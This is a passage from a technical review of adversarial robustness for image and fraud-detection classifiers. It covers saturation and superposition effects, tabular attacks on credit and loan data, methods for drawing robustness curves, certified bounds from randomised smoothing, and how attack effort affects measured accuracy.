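| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original pictures and level 16, the ordinarily trained network lost only 2.1 points of clean accuracy, so the task had become only slightly harder. The adversarially trained network lost 5.5 points of clean accuracy over the same range, from 85.4% to 79.9%, while its accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% to 79.4%.

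Levels 4 and 8 give a fairer comparison. The adversarially trained networks had a clean accuracy of 80.4% at both levels, but their accuracy under attack was 64.0% at level 4 and 78.1% at level 8. Networks with the same design, training method and clean accuracy can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy under the same attack. This doesn't show that one network is the better classifier, because each was tested on a different version of the test pictures.

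In a fully saturated picture, every value is 0 or 1, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can't push any of them past 0.5. A classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of 0 and 1 recovers the original picture exactly, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget below 0.5. At intermediate saturation levels, rounding throws away some useful detail, but a network could still learn to ignore small changes to values close to 0 or 1.

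The same logic applies to handwritten digits, where most pixel values are already near 0 or 1. Ding and colleagues blurred the edges of MNIST digits, which creates more intermediate values. At the strongest blur, ordinary training gave a clean accuracy of about 99.1%, compared with 99.3% on the original digits. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 fell from 95.1% to 83.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 97.9%. When they instead rounded every value to 0 or 1, accuracy under attack rose to 98.1%.

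A weak attack can't explain that last result. Ding and colleagues used a training method that produces proofs of robustness. Their network for the rounded digits reached 97.65% clean accuracy and 97.00% certified accuracy. On the original digits, the same method certified only 62.3%.

They also tested two explanations for the effect of saturation. One was that saturation leaves the attacker fewer valid ways to alter a picture, because a value of 1 can't go any higher. It does leave far fewer, but when they let the attacker go outside the valid range, robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4% on fully saturated pictures and from 43.2% to 43.0% on the originals.

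The other explanation was that saturation moves pictures of different classes further apart, which should make them easier to separate robustly. To test this, Ding and colleagues shrank the contrast of rounded and original digits until the average distance between classes matched that of blurred digits. At one such distance, robust accuracy was 98.6% for the rounded digits, 94.6% for the originals and 91.3% for the blurred ones. Distance between classes therefore isn't enough to predict how robust a trained network will be. This makes Yang and colleagues' finding that the classes in common datasets are far apart less reassuring in practice, though it doesn't weaken their argument that a robust classifier exists. Rounding fits these results better, because shrinking the contrast of a two-valued picture still leaves a wide gap between its two values.

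Differences in exposure are common in practice, while harsh saturation is unusual. When Ding and colleagues brightened or darkened CIFAR-10, models with ordinary training kept almost the same clean accuracy, but adversarially trained models varied a lot in both clean and robust accuracy. The same training method could therefore get different robustness scores on images taken with different camera settings.

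Models can be more robust on a dataset that is harder to classify. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, ordinary training reached 92.7% clean accuracy, and adversarial training reached 65.3% accuracy under attack. When Ding and colleagues kept only the outlines of the clothes, clean accuracy with ordinary training fell to 88.3%, but accuracy under attack with adversarial training rose to 86.6%.

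### Superposition

Suppose a network has to distinguish ten classes, but its last internal layer has only five dimensions. It represents each class as a direction in that space. At most five directions can all be at right angles to one another, so some of the class directions must partly overlap. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and several researchers suspect that it makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

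Overlap causes interference. If a network represents an input as a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1, each with strength $a_i$, then measuring feature j in the combined representation h gives

$$v_j\cdot h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's real strength. The sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with this feature's direction. Ordinary inputs activate few features at a time, so the sum stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that never occurs in real data, so that their interference adds up.

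Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack for a simple linear network. The network compresses its input x into a representation $h=W_e x$ and gives class c the score $w_c\cdot h$. To turn class j into class k, the attacker needs to raise the difference between their scores, which a perturbation δ changes by $(w_k-w_j)\cdot W_e\delta$. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the change is largest for

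$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\frac{W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)}{\|W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j)\|_2}$$

This is the ℓ2 counterpart of the FGSM step against a linear model. The attacker changes each input in proportion to $v_i\cdot(w_k-w_j)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which that input moves the representation. So the attacker also uses inputs that have nothing to do with either class, as long as their directions overlap with $w_k-w_j$.

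In a two-dimensional example from the paper, class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (1, 1)/√2, its dot product with (−1, 1) is zero, and the attacker doesn't change the inputs for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (1, −1)/√2 instead, the dot product is −√2. Lowering those inputs then helps the attacker more than changing the inputs for class 1 or class 2, whose dot products are −1 and 1. Both arrangements use the same two dimensions, so we can't predict which attacks will work from the number of dimensions a compressed network uses alone.

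Stevinson and colleagues trained such networks on an artificial task. Each class has its own group of inputs, and the correct label is the class whose inputs have the largest sum. Because they knew this rule, they could recompute the correct label after every attack, and they counted an attack as successful only if it had not changed that label. PGD's perturbations closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. For a linear network, this mostly confirms that PGD was working.

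Their controls are more informative. With as many dimensions as classes, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the others, and none of 1,000 attack attempts succeeded. Next they kept two dimensions and increased the number of classes from two to eight. Clean accuracy went from 100.0% to 99.6%, while accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.1 fell from 100.0% to 56.3%. Classifying eight classes is a different task from classifying two, but the clean scores don't show the difference in robustness. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not affect its inputs.

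A smaller network is also a less capable one, so they separated crowding from size by varying both. At a budget of 0.2, accuracy under attack was as follows:

| Size of the network | One class per dimension | Two per dimension | Three per dimension | Four per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding lowers robustness at both sizes. The larger network is more robust at the same level of crowding, except when there is only one class per dimension.

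These figures come from attacks, and at least one of them looks too high. With four classes in two dimensions, accuracy under attack is 88.1% at a budget of 0.1 and 99.4% at a budget of 0.5, but true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. PGD probably overshot smaller perturbations that would have succeeded, because a large perturbation often changes the correct label too, and then the attempt doesn't count.

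In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) ran a related experiment that tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. Their small network compresses 100 features into 20 units and then tries to reconstruct them. The network can store more features when they are rarely active, so changing how often they are active controls the amount of superposition. Attacks generally did more damage when there was more superposition, but vulnerability dipped at the point where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. When they trained the same kind of network adversarially, it used less superposition, and networks with ordinary training had about twice as much interference on average. The experiment supports superposition as a cause of vulnerability, but it scored networks on reconstruction error, so it doesn't show how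 robustness differs between two models with equal clean accuracy.

The evidence from real images is much weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They inserted a bottleneck layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the final scores. They then attacked the networks using PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 50 steps and five restarts.

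| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

This reverses the pattern in the artificial task, since clean accuracy varies by more than 30 points and accuracy under attack by only 2.3. Accuracy on blurred and noisy pictures fell along with clean accuracy, while robust accuracy stayed low and flat, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't simply a result of reduced capacity. That may be right, but the same figures don't fit their own explanation well. If crowding in the last layer were the main cause of vulnerability, the network with ten dimensions for ten classes should be much more robust than the one with two. Instead it is only slightly more accurate under attack and retains a smaller share of its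 correct answers. Perhaps all four networks are too close to the floor at 2/255, and a smaller budget would separate them.

An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite trend. The researchers added the bottleneck to an already trained network, and retention fell as the bottleneck narrowed. Clean accuracy also fell, from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two. The conflict suggests that the result depends on whether the rest of the network can adapt to the bottleneck during training.

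Stevinson and colleagues compared the pattern of each attack on real pictures with the pattern that the overlap between classes would predict. At an attack strength of 2/255, the average correlation was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. So interference between classes shapes which perturbations work when the last layer is crowded, though it doesn't seem to determine how many pictures the model still classifies correctly under attack.

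The most relevant test would vary crowding without changing clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks suitable for this when they repeated the experiment with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Across bottlenecks of 20 to 100 dimensions, clean accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 83.2%, while average interference between classes ranged from 0.05 to 0.16. But they report only clean accuracy and measures of interference for these networks, not accuracy under attack. With the same design on CIFAR-10, reducing the bottleneck from ten dimensions to two lowered clean accuracy from 97.2% to 94.5% and raised interference from 0.12 to 0.60.

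Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in ImageNet networks that other researchers had trained to resist ℓ2 attacks of different sizes. Nobody can measure superposition directly in such networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to rebuild another network's internal values from a few active features at a time. The more robust the ImageNet network was, the more accurately the autoencoder could rebuild its values. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard more detail. Their internal values would then vary in fewer ways and be easier to rebuild, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

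Superposition can't be the only cause. The earlier version of Stevinson and colleagues' paper includes a network that adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network had perfect clean accuracy and stored its features at right angles, but an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.005 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Training designed to allow proofs of robustness raised its accuracy at that budget to 85%. PGD could still break the network at larger budgets by disrupting the same internal calculation.

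Developers also compress networks to save memory or computing time. Stevinson and colleagues cite work by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues that found a tension between efficient representations and robustness. The results of Stevinson and colleagues give a reason to expect such a tension, but they come from a bottleneck in front of the final scores, which is a poor proxy for compressing a whole network.

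### Fraud detection

Outside image classification, clean accuracy can mislead even without an attacker. Only 0.17% of the transactions in CCFD, a credit-card dataset, are fraudulent, so a model that approves everything is 99.83% accurate. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, therefore scored fraud detectors by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged transactions that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of frauds the model flags. A perfect ranking of transactions scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of frauds in the data.

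In one experiment, researchers trained small neural networks on four financial datasets and attacked them with a version of PGD for tabular data. The attack used 10 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, measured after the columns were put on a common scale. On CCFD, the score fell from 0.683 to 0.598. On Sparkov, a simulated set of card transactions, it fell from 0.626 to 0.005, which is about what random ranking would achieve.

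Most of this contrast comes from letting the attack change any column freely, which gave the score of 0.005 but produced no valid transactions. Sparkov records the customer's state and the type of purchase as sets of columns in which exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The attack turned these into fractions, so a purchase might be part groceries and part petrol, and a bank's software could reject such a record before it reached the model. When Zeng and colleagues forced every step of the attack to produce valid categories, the score under attack was 0.440. When they also stopped the attacker from changing columns that a real fraudster couldn't control, it was 0.501, a fall of 20%, compared with 12% on CCFD.

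The CCFD figures are also very uncertain. Zeng and colleagues repeated each experiment with three random seeds, and the standard deviation across them was 0.189 for the clean score and 0.262 for the score under attack. They used a tenth of the data and kept a fifth of that for testing, which leaves about ten frauds in the test set, so ranking two or three of them differently can change the score a lot. Sparkov's test set has about 155 frauds, and its scores varied much less across seeds. CCFD's columns are also anonymised mixtures of the original information, so we can't tell which perturbations correspond to possible transactions.

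A better comparison in the same benchmark uses only Lending Club loan records, and the model predicts which borrowers will default. The undefended network scored 0.308 on clean records. An attacker who could alter only the fields under a borrower's control, and had to keep the loan's instalments consistent with its size and interest rate, reduced this to 0.105. About a fifth of the loans default, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.20. The score under attack was below that because the attack made defaulters look safer than reliable borrowers. With adversarial training, the network scored 0.316 under the same attack, slightly above the undefended network's clean score.

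## How to measure a robustness curve

Most of the experiments above tested each model at one budget, which gives one point on its robustness curve. Drawing the rest takes an estimate of the minimum adversarial distance of every test input. Two imaginary classifiers, each tested on ten inputs, show how the distances determine the curve. In units of 1/255, the distances are:

- Model A: 0, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7
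- Model B: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13

Each model misclassifies one of the ten inputs before any attack, so both have 90% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy at each budget is the share of inputs whose distance is larger than that budget.

| Budget ε (in 1/255) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 10% | 50% |
| 8 | 0% | 50% |
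| 10 | 0% | 30% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% |

Model A loses no inputs up to an attack budget of 2 and has lost all of them by 7. Model B loses four inputs by 2 and then no more until 9. Testing only at a budget of 4 would give both models a robust accuracy of 50%.

In a real evaluation, the distance from each input to its nearest adversarial example is unknown. An evaluator can estimate it by running a fixed-budget attack at many budgets, or by running an attack that searches directly for the smallest perturbation that works. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) used both methods in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, with PGD for their ℓ∞ curves and a minimum-norm attack for their ℓ2 curves.

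### Sweeping a grid of budgets

With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the norm, the test inputs and a list of budgets in increasing order, starting at 0.
2. Run the model on the clean inputs. The share it gets right is the curve's value at 0.
3. At the next budget, attack every input that the model still gets right. When an attack succeeds, save the perturbation and its size.
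4. Carry the successes forward. A perturbation of size 3 also fits within budgets of 4, 5 and 6, so the input counts as wrong at all of them and needs no further attack.
5. For each input that survives, start the next search from the perturbation where the last one ended, and run at least one more search from a new random point.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no inputs survive or the list runs out, then plot the share of survivors against the budget.

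Step 5 saves time because a failed search usually ends at a perturbation that has narrowed the correct class's lead, and a slightly larger budget may be enough to cause a misclassification. But a search that starts there can also get stuck near the same poor solution, which is why the extra random start is needed. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) describes a similar gradual increase, in which the budget grows by a fixed factor until the attack succeeds or the budget reaches a maximum. The paper uses this in adversarial training to avoid producing models that resist attacks up to one budget but fail just beyond it.

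Carrying successes forward also guarantees that the curve never rises, so it would have prevented the impossible rise in Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task. But it also hides any fall in an attack's success rate at a larger budget, which Carlini and colleagues treat as a sign that the attack is probably flawed. It therefore makes sense to attack a small sample of inputs from scratch at every budget as well.

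A grid gives the curve only at the chosen budgets. Carlini and colleagues suggest instead running a binary search on each input to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) used five rounds of search between 0 and 32/255, enough to narrow 32 levels to one. If the smallest successful budget were 5/255, the attack would succeed at 16/255 and 8/255, fail at 4/255, then succeed at 6/255 and 5/255. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2020) used a similar method to draw its curves, with 20 steps at each budget for iterative white-box attacks.

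Binary search is more sensitive than a grid to an attack that misses an existing adversarial example. If the attack misses one at 16, all later rounds use budgets above 16, and the recorded distance will be too large even if the same attack would have succeeded at 8. An upward sweep of the grid would have tried 8 before 16.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-norm attack produces the whole curve from one run per input.

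1. Record a distance of 0 for every input that the model gets wrong when clean.
2. Run the attack once on each of the others, and record the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer to a wrong one.
3. If the attack finds no such perturbation, record infinity.
4. Sort the distances. At any budget ε, the estimated robust accuracy is the share of inputs with a distance greater than ε.

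With N inputs, the curve is a staircase that drops by 1/N at each recorded distance. For Model B, it drops twice at 1, twice at 2, and once each at 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. A reader can later find the accuracy at a budget of 5 from the curve without attacking the model again. A recorded distance of infinity reflects a weakness in the attack more than robustness in the model, because an attacker with no size limit can always replace the picture with one from another class.

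The attack has to solve this problem for each input:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+\delta)\ne y,\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value in the valid range. The condition on the model's answer is either true or false, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Attacks therefore use the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

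$$L(x')=s_y(x')-\max_{j\ne y}s_j(x')$$

The margin is positive when the model classifies the image correctly and negative when it doesn't. The gradient of the margin shows how to change the image to lower it.

Making the margin negative while keeping the perturbation small is difficult. An older attack by Carlini and Wagner combines the two aims in a weighted sum. The right weight differs from picture to picture, and finding it requires repeating the attack. For a comparison in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) ran this attack for nine rounds of up to 250 steps per picture. Other attacks, such as the FAB attack in AutoAttack, move along the decision boundary towards the original picture, but each step takes a fairly large amount of computation.

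### The radius rule in FMN and APGDmin

Pintor and colleagues' own attack, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), is close to PGD with a budget that changes at every step. Let $\epsilon_k$ be this changing budget, or radius, at step k, and let $\delta^*$ be the smallest successful perturbation so far. The radius follows this rule:

$$\epsilon_k=\begin{cases}\|\delta_{k-1}\|_p+\dfrac{L}{\|\nabla L\|_q} & \text{if no perturbation has worked yet}\\[2ex] \epsilon_{k-1}(1+\gamma_k) & \text{if an earlier one worked but the current one fails}\\[1ex] \min\big(\epsilon_{k-1}(1-\gamma_k),\ \|\delta^*\|_p\big) & \text{if the current one works}\end{cases}$$

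The fraction in the top line is the distance formula for a linear classifier, with the network's gradient in place of the weights. The q denotes the dual norm. FMN treats the network as linear around the current image, estimates the distance to the boundary, and sets the radius to reach it. Once FMN has crossed the boundary, it shrinks the radius after each success and expands it after each failure.

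After setting the radius, FMN takes one gradient step to lower the margin, pulls the perturbation back inside the radius if it is outside, and clips the pixel values to the valid range. In Pintor and colleagues' experiments, the fraction $\gamma_k$ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls smoothly to 0.0001, so the radius changes by smaller amounts as the run goes on.

Suppose an input's true distance is 5 and FMN has just found a working perturbation of size 6, with $\gamma_k$ at about 0.05. If the search succeeds whenever the radius is at least 5, FMN shrinks the radius to 5.70, 5.42, 5.14 and then 4.89. No perturbation works at 4.89, so FMN expands the radius to 5.13, where it finds a slightly smaller working perturbation. The radius keeps crossing 5 in smaller and smaller steps, and FMN returns the smallest perturbation that worked.

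Scionis and colleagues applied the same rule to APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that halves its step size when progress stalls. Their attack, APGDmin, also starts from the linear estimate of the boundary. It shrinks its radius towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure. It scales the step size in proportion to the radius, because a step that suits a radius of 8 would overshoot at a radius of 2. At set checkpoints, it can halve the step size and return to the best adversarial image so far.

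FMN often converges quickly. On three defended CIFAR-10 networks, it came within 10% of its final ℓ∞ distance after 14 to 22 queries on average, although it needed 631 queries on one MNIST network under the ℓ1 norm. FMN can also do at least as well as PGD at a single budget. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.1/255, FMN succeeded on 55.2% of the images and PGD on 51.0%, with 1,000 queries each. On a VGG-16, both succeeded on 49.0%.

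Like PGD, FMN can miss small perturbations when gradients are noisy or flat. On Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network, FMN's median ℓ∞ distance was 0.339, while a boundary attack in the same comparison reached 0.330. If FMN records a distance of 9 for an input whose true distance is 5, the curve is too high at every budget from 5 up to 9, but it still falls smoothly as the budget grows.

### The smallest distance over several attacks

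A successful perturbation proves that the true distance is no larger than its size. Every recorded distance is therefore an upper bound, and if several attacks have run on the same input, the smallest of their distances is the closest to the truth:

$$r(x)\le d(x)=\min_{a}\,d_a(x)$$

Three of Model A's inputs have true distances of 3, 4 and 5. One attack finds perturbations of size 3, 7 and 5 for them, and another finds 6, 4 and 8. At a budget of 5, the first attack fails on one input and the second fails on two. Choosing the better attack for the whole set would give a robust accuracy of 33%. But the correct figure is 0%, because for every input at least one attack found a perturbation within the budget.

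Carlini and colleagues recommend this input-by-input minimum, but note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks in *AttackBench* (2025), and no implementation matched the combined minimum on every model. Different attacks do better on different inputs, so adding a weaker attack can still lower the curve.

The attacks must use the same norm and the same inputs. AttackBench identifies each picture by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so that results can be matched even when attacks process the pictures in a different order. It also keeps the best adversarial picture from the whole run, because many implementations return only the last one. The same minimum can include successes from a grid sweep if the evaluator saved the actual size of each perturbation.

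### What each procedure costs

In the ten-input example, suppose that an attack always succeeds when an adversarial perturbation exists within its budget. A sweep over every whole-number budget attacks each input once per budget until an attack succeeds, so the number of attacks is the sum of the distances, which is 43 for Model A and 61 for Model B. Attacking all nine correctly classified inputs at every budget until the curve reached zero would take 63 attacks for Model A and 117 for Model B. Binary search with five rounds takes 45 for either model, and a minimum-norm attack takes nine.

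These counts exaggerate the difference, because one minimum-norm run may take more steps than one fixed-budget run. When Mura and colleagues measured the time directly, their tuned version of FMN took about 5 seconds to produce its distances, and APGD with binary search took about 20. The 5 seconds exclude the tuning, which tried 32 settings on a batch of 128 pictures and took 263 seconds for one configuration of the attack. They tuned 12 configurations for each model, which would take more than 50 minutes at that rate. The tuning is worthwhile only if it saves time over many pictures or produces a tighter curve.

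Scionis and colleagues made a broader comparison by counting queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the model. At a single ℓ∞ budget, AutoAttack used between 183 and 6,691 queries per picture. It used the most on the most robust models, because it stops working on a picture once an attack succeeds. To approximate AutoAttack's curve, they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points with straight lines. If about 45% of the pictures survive on average across the ten budgets, the total is roughly 45,000 queries per picture. Their own sets of minimum-norm attacks produce a whole curve with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture.

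Using less compute for the curve sacrificed little precision at the standard budgets. On 13 models not used to choose the attacks, the 12,000-query set gave ℓ∞ robust accuracies that averaged 0.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's, and were therefore slightly less tight. Under ℓ2, they were 1.5 points lower.

A fixed-budget attack with a search over budgets can still give a tighter curve than a minimum-norm attack. In AttackBench, which limited every attack to 2,000 passes per image, APGD with such a search had the best average score for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, ahead of every minimum-norm attack. For ℓ1 on ImageNet, it scored slightly better than the minimum-norm attack PDPGD but took three times as long, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to the search and to the way its original code works. For a complete curve, starting with a minimum-norm attack usually takes less computation, but someone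 who needs robust accuracy at only one budget has little reason to compute a curve.

### Certified accuracy as a lower curve

Both procedures give upper bounds, and certified accuracy gives a lower one. For some models, a certification method can compute a certified radius c(x) for each correctly classified input, such that no perturbation smaller than c(x) changes the answer. Inputs that the model gets wrong, or for which the method proves nothing, have a radius of 0. The certified radius can't exceed the true distance, and the true distance can't exceed the one an attack finds, so at every budget

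$$\Pr\big[c(x)>\varepsilon\big]\ \le\ \mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \Pr\big[d(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

The certified curve plots the share on the left against ε. Suppose Model A's certified radii are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and an imperfect attack finds distances of 0, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 7. At a budget of 3, certified accuracy is 10% and accuracy under attack is 80%. The true figure is 70%, but an evaluator would know only that it lies between 10% and 80%.

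Randomised smoothing can produce such radii even for large networks. It turns a network into a voting classifier, which adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. A small perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote can't change much.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning class. Among all classifiers with that share, the one that loses votes fastest under attack has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. After an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε, its share is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma)$, where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The winning class keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which gives

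$$c(x)=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a radius of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify, so the curve starts lower.

The guarantee covers the voting classifier, not the original network, so the attacks that supply the upper curve must target the voting classifier too. Evaluators can't compute p exactly, so they use a cautious estimate from a sample of noisy copies, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%. Sampling also limits the radius they can certify. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the largest certifiable radius at that confidence with σ = 0.25 is about 0.95, so the certified curve drops to zero there however robust the classifier is. An ℓ2 certificate also guarantees a much smaller radius under ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10,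 an ℓ2 radius of 0.58 covers ℓ∞ perturbations only up to about 2.7/255.

Randomised smoothing yields a radius for each input, and these radii give a robustness curve without extra computation. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020. Only five examined a wide range of budgets, and three of those were about randomised smoothing.

The gap between the certified and attacked curves is narrow for some networks trained for certification. It is 0.4 points for the small certified network on RobustBench. For Ding and colleagues' network for rounded digits, it is at most 0.65 points, the difference between its clean and certified accuracy. Each figure is for one budget, and the gap may be wider at others.

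For the models with the highest accuracy under attack, the gap between the lower and upper curves can be very wide. Adversarial training doesn't prove robustness, so without a separate proof, the true robust accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison could be anywhere from 0% to 75.28%. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that methods for proving robustness often work only on networks designed for them. For other networks, evaluators often have only the upper curve, and its height depends on how thorough the attack was.

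## How the effort of the attack changes the result

Researchers use "attack strength" to mean either the perturbation budget or the attack effort, which is how hard the attacker searches within that budget. Measured accuracy falls as either one grows, but for different reasons. A larger budget gives the attacker more perturbations to choose from, so true robust accuracy can fall. More effort doesn't change true robust accuracy; it only brings the measured accuracy closer to it. A high robustness curve may therefore be the result of a robust model or a weak search.

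In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, an early version of their 2020 benchmark paper, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks on 16 image classifiers, 14 of which had some kind of defence. They plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget with the number of steps or queries fixed, and against the number of steps or queries with the budget fixed (at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10).

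Two of their CIFAR-10 models look equally robust under FGSM, a single-step attack, where both scored 56.0% at 8/255. One is a network trained with PGD adversarial training, and the other is ADP, an ensemble of networks trained to make diverse predictions. Under BIM, which is PGD without the random start, the adversarially trained network scored 48.3% and the ensemble 12.2%.

Dong and colleagues consider the effort curve informative in its own right. If one model's accuracy drops to zero after 10 steps and another's after 100, they call the second more resistant, even though both have a worst-case accuracy of zero. Carlini and colleagues had earlier argued that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Their objection seems right for white-box attacks, because someone who has the model can let the search run longer, so only the level at which accuracy settles matters.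 A black-box attacker has to query somebody else's system, which may limit the number of queries, so the whole curve can matter for these attacks.

Counting steps can also be unfair, because some attacks need much more computation per step than others. PGD needs the gradient of one loss, while some older attacks need the gradient of every class's score. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* that researchers have largely overlooked how much computation attacks need, and they include it in their threat models. Counting forward and backward passes through the model is a simpler remedy.

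### From 10 steps to 200

Huang and colleagues ran the same attack on 42 models, first with 10 steps and then with 200. Each model was a frozen pretrained vision encoder, which turns a picture into a list of features, with a linear classifier trained on top to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. The attack was PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and five restarts at each of two step sizes. The test set had 994 pictures.

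Their results measure a form of retention with an unusual survival rule. For each correctly classified picture, they identified the wrong class with the highest score before the attack. The picture survived if the correct class still scored higher than that class after the attack, even if a third class had overtaken both. For the same perturbations, this figure is always at least as high as ordinary retention.

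Retention fell from 60.1% to 8.4% for ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer. DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, lost only 2.0 percentage points. Across the 42 models, retention at 10 steps had almost no relationship with the later loss (rank correlation −0.006). More than a third of the pictures that survived 10 steps failed at 200.

The pattern also appears without the unusual rule. Huang and colleagues ran a standard attack, which succeeds with any wrong label, with 10 steps and then with 100. The robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-Small, a modern convolutional network, fell from 55.5% to 28.0%, while that of the older ResNet-18 fell from 39.8% to 38.1%. An evaluator who stopped at 10 steps would have wrongly judged ConvNeXt-Small to be the more robust of the two.

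In a further run, increasing the attack from 200 to 500 steps lowered ViT-B/16's retention from 8.2% to 5.9%, so even 200 steps had missed some adversarial examples. But the ranking of the 42 models by accuracy lost was almost the same at both step counts.

### Drift

The 10-step attack does produce a useful warning, though it isn't in the survival rate. Huang and colleagues call it drift, and it measures how much the iterative attack gains over a single step. For one picture, let $D_1$ be the amount by which a single gradient step lowers the correct class's lead over its competitor, and let $D_k$ be the amount by which the best perturbation from a k-step attack lowers it. Let $L$ be the largest drop that the gradient at the clean picture predicts within the budget. Then

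$$\rho_k=\frac{D_k-D_1}{L}$$

For an ℓ2 attack, $L$ is ε times the length of the gradient. Dividing the gain by $L$ makes models comparable, since multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant would otherwise inflate the gain.

Suppose the correct class leads by 3.0 and the gradient predicts a drop of at most 2.0. One step lowers the lead by 1.2, and ten steps lower it by 2.4. The drift is (2.4 − 1.2)/2.0 = 0.6, and the picture survives with a lead of 0.6. With the budget fixed, the clean lead $M$, the one-step drop and the predicted drop don't depend on the number of steps. More steps can therefore defeat the picture only by raising the drift, and it falls when

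$$\rho_k\ge\frac{M-D_1}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 0.9. If 200 steps reach a drift of 1.0, the picture fails.

In a linear model, drift is always zero because the first step finds the worst perturbation. A large drift means that the attack gained by turning away from the initial gradient direction. Huang and colleagues checked this on 600 saved perturbations from six encoders and found a rank correlation of 0.982 between drift and the gain from sideways movement. If the best path curves a lot, ten steps are unlikely to reach its end. In a subset of 20 encoders, those with more drift at 10 steps also tended to gain more drift between 10 and 200 steps (correlation 0.884).

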